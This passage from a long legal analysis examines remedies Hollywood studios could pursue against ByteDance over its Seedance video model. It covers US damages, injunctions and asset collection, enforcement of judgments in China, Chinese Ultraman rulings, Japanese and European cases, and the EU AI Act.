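ByteDance's profit for those six months was $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, so $150 million is about a day and a third of profit.

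Ten thousand works is plausible only because television episodes can count as separate works. In *Columbia Pictures Television v. Krypton* (1997), the Ninth Circuit treated each episode of several series as its own work, and a jury later awarded $31.68 million for 440 episodes. If ByteDance had copied all 42 episodes of *Stranger Things* in the United States to train its model, Netflix could claim up to $6.3 million for that series. Counting every episode would be much harder to defend for outputs. A clip that shows one character from the series does not obviously copy all 42 episodes, and ByteDance would cite the Mickey Mouse ruling.

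Courts often award less than the maximum. Telewizja Polska, the Polish broadcaster that streamed 51 episodes to American viewers, had to pay $60,000 for each, about $3.1 million in total. Anthropic settled *Bartz* in 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The studios would need a very long list of works or a very high award for each to reach such a sum.

For anti-circumvention claims, the U.S. Code instead allows statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, regardless of the work's value. One act for each of 1,000 films would bring at most $2.5 million, a small fraction of the maximum for willful infringement. The formula favors plaintiffs with many low-value works. The YouTube creators suing ByteDance Inc. are far from proving one violation for each of the 3.1 million videos behind the HD-VILA-100M dataset, but if they did, the range would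 be $620 million to $7.75 billion.

### What an injunction could require

Section 502 of the Copyright Act lets a court issue an injunction, an order to prevent or stop infringement. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a studio that wins its case must still show that it has suffered irreparable harm and that money would not make up for it. The judge also considers the hardship to both sides and the public interest. A studio could argue that it loses control of its characters when anyone can put them in any scene. ByteDance would reply that companies routinely license characters, which suggests that money would be adequate compensation.

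Delay would weaken a request for a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial. In *Oakland Tribune v. Chronicle Publishing* (1985), the Ninth Circuit treated a long delay as a sign that the plaintiff's need was not urgent. A studio that wrote to ByteDance in February but did not sue until autumn would need a good explanation, such as failed negotiations.

An injunction could be quite broad. In the Mickey Mouse case, the appeals court upheld an order that covered Disney characters the defendant had not yet copied, because he was likely to continue infringing. An order against ByteDance might require it to filter all of a studio's characters, or to suspend Seedance for American users until the filters worked. Such an order could cost ByteDance more than paying $15 million in damages, because it would apply to the product the company was trying to sell and would continue after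 the case ended. If ByteDance disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt and impose fines that grew over time.

A US court could issue an injunction ordering a company under its jurisdiction to act abroad to prevent infringement in the United States. The Supreme Court accepted that principle in *Steele v. Bulova* (1952), a trademark case about watches sold in Mexico. An injunction could therefore require engineers in Beijing to change the software that serves American accounts. The court could not stop ByteDance from making clips for viewers in China, because an injunction does not make US copyright law apply worldwide.

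### App stores, cloud hosts and site-blocking

Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure extends an injunction to the defendant's officers, employees and agents, and to anyone else who knowingly acts "in active concert or participation" with the defendant, if they have actual notice of the order. ByteDance Inc. would be bound if it helped a sister company evade an injunction, but not merely because they belong to the same corporate group.

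Courts have disagreed about how much an independent service provider must do to help enforce an order against someone else. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a New York judge held that Cloudflare had to comply with an order against a copy of the music site Grooveshark, because its services helped users reach the site. The Seventh Circuit took a narrower view in *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), refusing to make a website remove defamatory posts when its operators had merely left them online after learning of the order.

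Apple and Google distribute CapCut and handle payments for it, so a studio could compare them to Cloudflare. A cloud company that knowingly ran Seedance in breach of a court order would be in a similar position. But most CapCut use is lawful, and a judge would probably hesitate to order the whole app removed if ByteDance could disable one feature.

Section 512(j) of the Copyright Act lets a judge order an internet provider to block a specific online location abroad, but the copyright owner first needs a claim against the provider. *Cox v. Sony* made such claims harder to win. Congress has considered a more direct way to cut off foreign services.

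Congress had not passed a site-blocking law as of October 2026. Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act (FADPA) in January 2025, and Senator Thom Tillis followed with the Block BEARD Act, according to PYMNTS. Their sponsors merged the two bills into the DEFEND IP Act and introduced it on 24 September 2026. The sponsors emphasize that a US court would have to approve every blocking order and that providers could choose how to comply (Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill to Combat*, 2026). A competing bill from Representative Darrell Issa, the American Copyright Protection Act (ACPA), would also apply to virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location.

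Neither bill fits Seedance well, since both are meant for foreign pirate sites. Under either one, according to Van der Sar's *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*, a court could block a site designed mainly for infringement or marketed to promote it. The DEFEND IP Act would also cover a site with "no" commercially significant purpose besides infringement, and the ACPA would extend this to a site whose other purposes are "only limited". CapCut and Dreamina easily have enough other uses to fall outside both versions of that test. A studio would have to rely on marketing, and the *Bridgerton* posts that Netflix complained about are thin evidence for blocking an entire service. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name* that the DEFEND IP Act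 would fail at its stated purpose.

### Destroying copies, and perhaps the model

Section 503 lets a court impound infringing copies during a case and order them destroyed at the end. It also covers equipment used to make them, such as molds and film negatives. Applying the section to a folder of pirated films is straightforward, but it is much less certain whether it covers a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

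A studio could argue that the weights contain copies of its films because a short prompt can reproduce recognizable parts of them. It could also say that the weights are a modern version of a mold, since ByteDance uses them to produce infringing clips. ByteDance would answer that the weights do not store films and that nearly everything Seedance makes is lawful. The judge has discretion over whether to order destruction, and would be unlikely to order the whole model destroyed if they thought filters would solve the problem.

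*The New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models in its 2023 lawsuit, but no US court appears to have ordered the destruction of a major generative model in a copyright case. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded but kept its models. But in 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, acting under consumer protection law, required the photo app Everalbum to delete models trained on its users' pictures.

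The location of Seedance's weights would be the greater difficulty. US marshals could seize a server in Virginia but not one in Beijing, and ByteDance could restore a deleted file from another copy in minutes. A judge could order ByteDance to delete weights held abroad, but if the company had trained the model entirely in China, the order would be vulnerable on appeal because US law does not cover training done there.

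### If ByteDance did not appear

ByteDance has defended American lawsuits before, but Andres Guadamuz suggested that it might ignore one over Seedance. In that case, the court clerk would record a default and the studio would ask the judge for a default judgment. The judge would accept the complaint's factual allegations as true, except those about the amount of damages. In the Ninth Circuit, the judge must also check jurisdiction over an absent defendant and consider the strength of the claim and the amount of money at stake.

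Statutory damages suit this situation because the studio can seek them without ByteDance's accounts or proof of its own losses. A well-drafted allegation of willfulness would raise the maximum to $150,000 per work, though the judge could award much less. The studio could not recover more than its complaint demanded.

A studio that won by default would also learn nothing about Seedance's training data, and ByteDance could later ask the court to void the judgment, arguing that the studio had served the wrong company or that the court had lacked jurisdiction. A studio that expected a default would therefore be wise to prove service and jurisdiction in detail, even with nobody there to dispute them.

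With a valid judgment, the studio could question ByteDance about its property. The Supreme Court held in *Republic of Argentina v. NML Capital* (2014) that a creditor could seek information about a debtor's assets around the world, even though it might not be able to seize them all. Creditors collect through the procedures of the state where they enforce the judgment. They can register a federal judgment in another district, so a studio that won in Los Angeles could pursue property in Delaware or New York.

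A plaintiff would usually have to wait for judgment before reaching a defendant's US assets. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a federal court could not freeze a defendant's assets merely to protect a future award of damages. A company with months of warning could therefore move its cash out of the country before the plaintiff could collect.

### The assets a studio could reach

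Whether a default judgment would be worth anything depends on which ByteDance company it is against, because a creditor can take that company's assets but normally not those of the rest of the group.

| Asset | Company that would have to lose | Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts and property in California | ByteDance Inc. | Seizure, or an order to its bank | It may not be liable for Seedance |
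| Apple's and Google's payments for CapCut subscriptions | Probably Bytedance Pte. Ltd., the listed developer | Order telling the app stores to pay the studio | The contracts decide which company they owe |
| Shares in ByteDance's US subsidiaries | The company that directly owns them | Attachment and a court-ordered sale | There may be holding companies in between |
| The 19.9 percent stake in TikTok's US joint venture | The company that holds the stake | Order diverting its distributions | The venture may not pay any |
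| Debts that US subsidiaries owe their parent | ByteDance Ltd., if it is the creditor | Order telling the subsidiary to pay the studio | The debt has to exist |

App-store payments are the easiest assets to collect for a claim over Seedance's US outputs, because they come from US customers and pass through Apple and Google, which would obey a court order. Kangol, the hat company, collected from a Chinese seller's Amazon account in much the same way.

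Reaching a parent's shares takes longer. A Delaware corporation's stock is legally located in Delaware, so a creditor can ask a court there to attach the shares and sell them. The mining company Crystallex used this route to collect from Venezuela, pursuing the state oil company's shares in the parent of the refiner Citgo. Because the oil company had not been the defendant, Crystallex had to prove that Venezuela controlled it so completely that the two counted as one, and it succeeded. A studio with a judgment against ByteDance Ltd. would face the same problem if an intermediate company held the shares.

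A studio that won only against the parent could not take money from the subsidiary's bank account, because the parent owns the subsidiary's shares, not its money. The studio could intercept dividends, loan repayments or fees that the subsidiary owed the parent, or sell the shares to a buyer who would then control the subsidiary. Collecting through the joint venture is even harder because it is a limited liability company, and Delaware law normally gives a member's creditor only a right to the distributions that the member would have received.

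These assets are large compared with a plausible award. Dong notes that ByteDance kept the revenue-earning part of TikTok's US business, and the private research firm Sacra estimated TikTok's US revenue at $27 billion in 2024. That estimate predates the restructuring, but a small fraction of it would cover $150 million. If a studio had a valid judgment against ByteDance Ltd. or Bytedance Pte. Ltd., the group would probably pay rather than risk a sale of its shares or the loss of its app-store income. Guadamuz's doubt is much more convincing for a judgment against a Beijing company that owned nothing in the United States.

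Courts in other countries might enforce a US judgment, but they are less likely to if it was won by default. Lucasfilm, which Disney later bought, won a $20 million default judgment in California against Andrew Ainsworth, an English designer who sold copies of *Star Wars* stormtrooper helmets online. In *Lucasfilm v. Ainsworth* (2009), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment because Ainsworth had not submitted to the California court or been present in the United States, and selling to Americans over the internet did not count as presence.

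Courts in Singapore and the Cayman Islands start from similar rules, so a US judgment against Bytedance Pte. Ltd. or ByteDance Ltd. would be much easier to enforce there if the company had defended the case. This gives ByteDance a reason not to appear in a US case if its American assets are small, and gives a studio a reason to accept slower litigation if the company will take part.

### Taking the judgment to China

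China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments, so its courts rely on reciprocity, meaning each country's courts are willing to enforce the other's judgments. DLA Piper (2024) notes that the Civil Procedure Law does not define the term. Chinese courts used to require proof that the foreign country had already enforced a Chinese judgment, and they rejected American judgments in 2009 and 2010 for lack of reciprocity.

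That changed in 2017, when a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment. According to Harris Sliwoski's *Enforcing U.S. Judgments in China*, it was the first American commercial money judgment enforced in China. In guidance published in January 2022, the Supreme People's Court said it could be enough that the foreign country's law would allow enforcement of Chinese judgments. ip fray's *Chinese court enforces $73 million U.S. judgment* (2025) reports that a court in Wuxi enforced a much larger California judgment. The court had refused earlier because the judgment was not yet final. This time it declined to reconsider the facts and held that differences between the two legal systems did not make enforcement contrary to China's public interest.

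The 2023 amendments to China's Civil Procedure Law added four articles on foreign judgments, including the first statutory list of grounds for refusal (Yu, 2023, *What's New for China's Rules on Foreign Judgments Recognition and Enforcement?*). A Chinese court must refuse a judgment if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction, the defendant was not lawfully summoned, or the winner obtained the judgment by fraud. It must also refuse if a Chinese court has already decided the same dispute, or if enforcement would violate basic principles of Chinese law or the country's sovereignty, security or public interest. The jurisdiction test includes whether the foreign court had an appropriate connection to the dispute. Jurisdiction based mainly on a trademark application, as in the MiniMax case, might not satisfy it.

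Chinese courts can recognize US default judgments if the record has no defects, but they examine them closely. In *Sunvalley Solar v. Baoding Tianwei*, a Chinese court rejected a US default judgment because the parties had agreed to arbitrate and the defendant's absence did not waive that agreement, according to *List of China’s Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments* (2026). A studio normally has no contract with ByteDance, but if its lawyers accepted Seedance's terms of use to generate evidence, they should check those terms for an arbitration clause.

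Copyright judgments face additional uncertainty because the Supreme People's Court expressly excluded intellectual property from its 2022 guidance, citing the "geographical attributes" of such cases. Gan (2022), in *Introductory Note to the Conference Summary of the Symposium*, criticizes the exclusion for leaving "a clear gap" about which rules apply instead. The exclusion does not amount to a ban. Yu (2025), in *Positive Cycle*, reports that a Beijing court enforced two South Korean judgments in December 2024 that required a company to transfer 38 Chinese trademarks. China Justice Observer's *The Second Time China Recognizes a South Korean Judgment* reports that a Shanghai court enforced a Korean order to pay $840,000 in royalties and remove a trademark.

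These Korean cases are only partly comparable. The Beijing dispute was about a broken agreement to transfer trademarks, and the Shanghai award was for unpaid royalties. A studio would be asking a Chinese court to collect damages from one of the country's most important technology companies for infringing an American copyright. Under the 2022 guidance's procedure for reciprocity cases, the court would also need the Supreme People's Court's approval before ruling.

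Even if a Chinese court agreed to enforce a US judgment, it might not enforce the full amount. The guidance lets Chinese courts refuse the part of an award that significantly exceeds the actual loss, and courts in Guangzhou have enforced compensation from American fraud judgments while rejecting punitive damages. An award of $150,000 per work with no evidence of loss would risk the same partial refusal. A studio that expected to collect in China would do better to prove a reasonable license fee and ask the American judge to state it separately. This would require more evidence than statutory damages do, and an absent defendant would not supply it.

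Harris Sliwoski says that preparing the American documents alone often costs more than $50,000, and considers enforcement rarely worthwhile for less than $1 million. A studio could afford that cost. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention would not make enforcement easier, because it excludes intellectual property. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, and China has not signed it.

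## Suing in China, Japan or Europe instead

A studio that won in California would need a second court case to collect in China, and it would probably have no US claim over training done there. It could avoid both problems by suing in China from the start. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, makes this possible. The United States joined it in 1989 and China in 1992. Each member must protect works from other members as it protects its own, without requiring registration. Each applies its own law, so a Chinese court would judge a claim over Darth Vader under Chinese copyright law.

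Chinese law also covers conduct that US law leaves out. Information Age reported that in February 2026, people with an account on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, could generate Seedance clips in JianYing, the Chinese version of CapCut. A Superman clip one of them made in Shanghai infringed no US copyright, but it may have infringed Warner Bros.' copyright in China. A Chinese court would have power over ByteDance's Beijing companies because they are based there, and the studio could serve them without using the Hague Service Convention.

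### Ultraman and Medusa in Chinese courts

China's first ruling on infringing AI output concerned a foreign work, the Japanese television superhero Ultraman. Tsuburaya Productions, which owns the character, had given a Shanghai company, SCLA, an exclusive license to use and enforce the copyright in China. In December 2023, SCLA found that a website called Tab generated images of Ultraman when a user typed the name, and it sued the operator for copying and adapting the character. The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on 8 February 2024, about a month after SCLA filed the case, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. The archive record of *SCLA v AI Company* (2024) describes the ruling as possibly the first anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable.

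The operator argued that it only passed prompts to another company's model. That argument failed because, as King & Wood Mallesons' *China’s First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* explains, China's rules on generative AI also apply to companies that offer someone else's model through a software connection. The court found that the operator had breached its duty of care because it had no complaint channel for copyright owners, did not warn users against infringement and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. The operator had started to filter keywords, but other prompts related to Ultraman still worked at the time of the trial. The court ordered it to improve the filters until normal use of the service could no longer generate pictures substantially similar to the originals, as Mondaq's *The Guangzhou Internet Court concludes first instance hearing* describes. The court refused to order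 the operator to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model.

This ruling could help a studio sue ByteDance. The court treated Tab's service as the one doing the copying when it produced protected characters from a short text prompt, and Seedance allegedly produced such characters in the same way. ByteDance also trained Seedance itself, so it could not leave its training data alone on the ground that it had not trained the model, as Tab did.

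The Hangzhou Internet Court dealt with a different kind of service on 25 September 2024, one that let users upload pictures and train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on that lets a general image model draw one subject reliably. Some users made Ultraman add-ons and shared them, so anyone else on the platform could produce him too. The plaintiff wanted to hold the platform responsible. The platform replied that it supplied a neutral tool, that users chose the pictures, and that it removed infringing material when an owner complained.

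The court agreed that the users, not the platform, had directly infringed. It also held that the platform did not have to check every upload in advance. But it found the platform liable for contributory infringement because it should have known what was happening and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) sets out the factors it weighed:

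- **Business model.** The platform earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing add-ons.
- **Obviousness.** Ultraman is famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the platform's own home page.
- **Consequences.** An add-on produced the character consistently, and other users could reuse it indefinitely.
- **Prevention.** The platform blocked the material after SCLA's lawsuit arrived, which proved that it could have done so earlier.

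The last factor resembles Warner Bros.' complaint about the timing of ByteDance's safeguards. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, report that the court ordered the platform to delete the published pictures and Ultraman add-ons, stop offering such add-ons and take effective steps against new ones. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling on 30 December 2024, according to Hogan Lovells.

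A platform can also win, as one did on 3 November 2025 in the Jinshan District Court in Shanghai. The case concerned an add-on for Medusa, a character from the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The court held the user, Li, liable for copying the character and distributing her online. The platform owed nothing because it had warned users, set up complaint and review procedures, removed the add-ons promptly, updated its screening and forwarded the owner's notices to Li, according to HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. ByteDance would probably cite this case and point to the guardrails it added after the studios' letters. The case is a closer match for a clip that a user made from an uploaded film still than for one made from a character's name alone.

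These rulings do not establish a settled rule. The Guangzhou court treated the service as a direct infringer, while the courts in Hangzhou and Shanghai asked whether the platform was at fault for its users' actions. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) describes the same division and notes that Chinese courts are not bound by one another's decisions. A studio could therefore improve its chances by choosing where in China to sue, if ByteDance's addresses and the place of infringement allowed more than one venue.

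### Training claims without a judgment

The closest Chinese precedent for a lawsuit over Seedance has produced no published ruling. iQiyi, one of China's largest video-streaming companies, sued MiniMax in Shanghai's Xuhui District Court over both the training and the output of MiniMax's AI model. It asked the court to stop the infringement and award about 100,000 yuan (some $14,000), according to Pandaily's *iQIYI Sues Minimax for Unauthorized Use of Content in Model Training*. MLex's *iQIYI sues Chinese AI startup MiniMax for copyright infringement in landmark case* (2025) reported that the court had heard the case by 1 January 2025. MiniMax later acknowledged in its share prospectus that some of its training data might lack authorization, according to Caixin Global's *Global Copyright Fight Heats Up Over AI Content Boom* (2026).

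Four illustrators brought another training claim against the developers of the image tool Trik in 2024. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) called it the first Chinese case to address whether training on copyrighted works infringes. It was then pending at the Beijing Internet Court. Some of these disputes may never produce a precedent. In January 2026, Chinese authorities described how a landmark AI copyright case had been resolved through mediation, according to MLex's *China details mediation-led resolution of landmark AI copyright case* (2026).

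Lawyers disagree about whether a Chinese court would find that unlicensed training infringes copyright. CMS's summary of the Hangzhou case, *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, calls it the first Chinese judgment to accept AI training as fair use. The judges favored leniency toward copying works for training and a stricter approach to what a model produces. But they were explaining why a platform was liable for its users' add-ons, and did not have to decide whether a developer may copy thousands of films. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, think a court would very likely find that unlicensed training infringes the right of reproduction. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) notes that China's copyright statute has no exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis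 of large collections of works. A studio's training claim would therefore have a sound basis in the statute, but judges who want to protect a young industry might resist it.

### How much Chinese courts award

The Ultraman cases disprove the claim that Chinese courts ignore foreign copyright owners. Disney and Pixar also won in 2016, when a Shanghai court ordered the Chinese companies behind the animated film *The Autobots* to pay them 1.35 million yuan (about $194,000) for copying two characters from *Cars*. The complaint about low awards is more accurate, at least for generative AI.

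| Case | Work | Who had to pay | Sought | Awarded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, 2024 | Ultraman (Japanese) | Website operator | 300,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan ($1,389) | Mondaq, Bird & Bird |
| Hangzhou, 2024 | Ultraman (Japanese) | Platform | 300,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) | Hogan Lovells, CMS |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Medusa (Chinese) | User | Not reported | 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) | Ma and colleagues |

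The Chinese owner of Medusa did not receive much more than the Ultraman plaintiffs, so these figures do not suggest a bias against foreigners. The plaintiffs in both Ultraman cases asked for little, and the Guangzhou court did not want to overburden providers while the industry was young, according to Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement*.

Awards can be much higher when the plaintiff proves infringement on a commercial scale. In July 2026, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld an award of 7.86 million yuan (about $1.16 million) to iQiyi for a single police drama, ITHome (2026) reported. The software company Xunlei had offered features that gathered pirated copies from more than sixty websites and let users stream or store them. The appeal judges held that Xunlei had assisted infringement rather than committed it directly, but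 left the amount unchanged. The award exceeded the 5 million yuan that Chinese law normally allows when the plaintiff cannot prove its loss or the infringer's profit. It was also more than seven times the US maximum for one work, although an American court might have counted each episode separately.

China's highest court awarded Meishe about ten times as much in its case against ByteDance. But Meishe and iQiyi are both Chinese companies, and neither case involved a generative model, so a studio could not count on a similar sum. An order like the one in Guangzhou would be more valuable to a studio than damages, because a Chinese court could enforce it directly against the company that runs Seedance.

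### China's rules for AI services

The duty of care in these cases comes partly from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to respect intellectual property. Article 7 requires developers to use training data from lawful sources and not to infringe other people's intellectual property. Providers must also label generated images and video (Article 12) and run an accessible complaint system (Article 15). More detailed labeling rules took effect in September 2025.

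A copyright owner can use a breach of the Measures as evidence of fault, as SCLA did in Guangzhou. It can also complain to a regulator, which may be cheaper than suing. But the Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they cover Seedance in Doubao or JianYing but are little help to a studio with a clip that an American makes in CapCut.

No Chinese regulator appears to have taken public action against ByteDance over the studios' works. The Chinese law firm Merits & Tree (2026), in its newsletter for February 2026, listed the accusations against Seedance separately from the internet regulator's campaign against false information that lacked an AI label. The authorities' annual campaign against online piracy, which began in May, did not make AI video models a priority. Its announced targets were services such as cloud storage, browsers and search engines that spread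 pirated films.

### Japan's inquiry

Japan's government responded to Seedance within a day of the launch. Clips of anime characters had prompted its inquiry. At a press conference on 13 February 2026, Kimi Onoda, the minister for intellectual property strategy, said the unauthorized use of existing works "cannot be overlooked". According to Jiji Press' *Japan Minister Onoda Raps ByteDance's New AI Video Model* (2026), the government planned to establish the facts and seek improvements while working with ByteDance. Kwaak's *ByteDance faces Japan scrutiny over AI clips using copyrighted characters* (2026) described the request more strongly, as a direction to act on illegal content that appeared to contain Japanese creators' material.

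The government had made a similar request to OpenAI in October 2025, after users of its video model Sora 2 generated characters from *One Piece*, *Pokémon* and other series. It could not order OpenAI to comply, as heise's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* noted. The most likely legal basis for both inquiries is the AI Promotion Act of 2025. Article 16 of the act lets the state investigate AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2*. However, the act imposes no direct penalties, as The Express Tribune points out. The government can ask questions, publish its findings and advise a company to change its product.

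Three days after Onoda spoke, ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards. In *ByteDance limits Seedance 2.0 after Japanese pressure*, Shinzo credits protests from Japan, including those of an anime industry association, for a later update that blocked famous characters. That link is hard to establish because Disney and Paramount had also written to ByteDance before it made the promise. The Japanese government does not appear to have announced any findings or sanctions since.

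A studio could sue in a Japanese court instead, especially since CapCut began offering Seedance to paying users there in the spring. A claim over training would be difficult even if ByteDance had trained the model in Japan. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows developers to copy works for data analysis without permission, provided the purpose is not to enjoy the works and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The exception would not excuse a clip that reproduces a recognizable character.

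### London and Munich on what a model contains

European courts have had to decide whether a model trained elsewhere is itself an illegal copy. If it is, a copyright owner could object to the model's presence in Europe even if European law doesn't cover the training.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty first claimed that training the model on its photographs infringed its copyright, but dropped the claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. That left a claim for secondary infringement, which in British law includes importing an "infringing copy" into the country. Getty argued that the model was such a copy.

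The High Court rejected that argument on 4 November 2025. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as software, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions that had generated its watermarks. Its copyright appeal was pending in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *WORLD Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026).

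Under the High Court's reasoning, a studio could not use British copyright law against Seedance merely because ByteDance had trained the model in China on the studio's films. Even a successful appeal by Getty might not help the studio, because someone has to bring the model into the UK before it can count as an import, and a customer in London who uses Seedance through CapCut may be sending prompts to a server in another country. The studio would have a stronger claim over the clips that British customers received.

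A week later, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result about a language model. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT returned much of the text in answer to simple requests. The court held on 11 November 2025 that the lyrics were still present in the model's weights in reproducible form, and that this "memorization" was itself a copy. Kangxin's *GEMA v. OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* (2026) describes the judgment as Europe's first judicial evaluation of generative AI training on copyrighted works. (A court in Hamburg had earlier ruled on the gathering of images for a training dataset.)

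OpenAI relied on the European exception for text and data mining. The judges accepted that the exception could cover copies a developer makes to analyze works, but not a lasting copy inside the model. They also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rejecting its argument that users had produced them by writing the prompts. The judgment was first-instance and open to appeal.

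The Munich ruling is the more useful one for a studio, but it concerned lyrics, which anyone can compare with a model's output word for word. A studio would have to persuade a court that a model that draws Darth Vader in new poses has memorized a protected image and not just a general idea of him. German copyright is also territorial, so a claim against the model itself would require a copy of the weights in Germany. The court's view of outputs is easier to apply. If a customer in Munich types "Darth Vader" and receives a recognizable clip, the studio could argue that ByteDance is responsible, as OpenAI was for the lyrics.

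### The EU AI Act's copyright duties

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including detecting and respecting opt-outs, the notices with which owners exclude their works from text and data mining. Providers must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a text-to-video model counts as general-purpose if its developer used enough computing power and it can perform a wide range of tasks, so Seedance 2.0 probably qualifies.

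These duties could matter for a model trained in China. Recital 106, part of the Act's introduction, states that a provider selling a model in the EU should comply regardless of where it trained the model. This is meant to keep companies from gaining an advantage by training in countries with weaker copyright rules. But a recital only guides how a law is interpreted, and ByteDance could argue that this one tries to extend European copyright to acts in Beijing. It would have a weaker case against the duty to publish a summary, which concerns information rather than copying.

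Warner Bros. might get a partial answer to its question about ByteDance's datasets from that summary once it is published, without suing. The Commission's template covers the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites but does not require a list of individual films. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For ByteDance, 3 percent would be billions of dollars. Only the Commission can impose these fines, and the Act gives a studio no damages and no claim of its own for a breach of these duties.

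Chinese developers take foreign rules into account. In August 2026, MiniMax released a video model called H3 under a public license that let people in most countries download and use it. The license excluded the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea, where users had to apply for separate approval. A company official cited rules on copyright, images of people and content safety, according to Park (2026). MiniMax still sold access to H3 worldwide through its API, so the restriction let it control how people used the model without leaving those markets.

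### Why the studios might stay out of these courts

As of early December 2026, no studio is known to have sued ByteDance over Seedance in China, Japan or Europe. In its first statement, the MPA complained specifically about the use of US works, and the studios that sued MiniMax filed in Los Angeles.

Suing in China would give a studio the most direct access to the developer. Chinese courts could consider the training, question the company that did it and enforce an order at its headquarters. However, the studio would have to collect much of its own evidence, because Chinese procedure has no equivalent of American discovery. It would also risk an unfavorable first ruling on training, which other Chinese developers could cite. The studio would also have to consider its business in China. Disney's theme park in Shanghai and Universal's in Beijing have state-owned partners, and every studio needs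 official approval to show its films in Chinese cinemas.

Germany looks better for a claim over recent outputs, if customers there can use Seedance. A studio could generate clips in Munich, rely on the GEMA ruling and ask for an injunction covering Germany. That would not settle the training claim or protect the studio's characters in other countries. A British case would be harder until the Court of Appeal takes a broader view of what a model contains. The Japanese government's inquiry cost the studios nothing, but it concerned Japanese creators' works, and the studios would have to sue separately over their own characters.

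In California, the studios can seek statutory damages and broad discovery, and they already have the MiniMax ruling there. A foreign lawsuit would make more sense as an addition to a US case, for example to stop the distribution of infringing clips in a country that a US injunction does not cover.

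## Pressure through market access, Congress and trade policy

ByteDance restricted Seedance 2.0 and postponed its launch abroad without a court order. Selling the model to Americans would strengthen the studios' copyright claims and their case for US jurisdiction, and would create income they could seize if they won. The threat of a lawsuit therefore mattered more as ByteDance prepared to expand.

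ByteDance promoted the model for professional film, e-commerce and advertising, as Dey noted in a Reuters report. An advertising agency that published a clip with a recognizable Spider-Man could also be sued, so business customers had reason to prefer a model with filters.

### Limits on faces, then on characters

ByteDance first restricted Seedance 2.0 before Hollywood complained. It opened a test version on Jimeng on 7 February. Two days later Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese technology outlet MediaStorm, showed that the model could recreate his voice, his office and the back of his body from a single photo and no voice recording, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*.

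The same day, Jimeng's operators stopped users from uploading realistic photos or videos of people as references. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reported that Jimeng and Doubao also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar. The operators cited "user feedback". Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) found no explanation from ByteDance and interpreted the change as an attempt to limit risk in advance. The studios' letters cannot have caused the change, because the first came four days later.

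Limits on fictional characters came after those complaints. On 15 February, ByteDance promised to "strengthen current safeguards" against the unauthorized use of intellectual property and likenesses, according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026). The same day, Li Liang, a vice president of Douyin, announced on Weibo that Seedance would temporarily stop generating realistic faces and protected characters, according to an AI-generated timeline published with Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026).

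Pan's demonstration concerned his own likeness, so it does not explain a block on characters. Complaints from the studios, the MPA and Japan's government probably prompted the new limits, but the public record does not show which mattered most. The limits did not satisfy the MPA, which wrote in its 20 February letter that its review of social media "continues to reveal" infringing clips, Axios reported.

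### The postponed global launch

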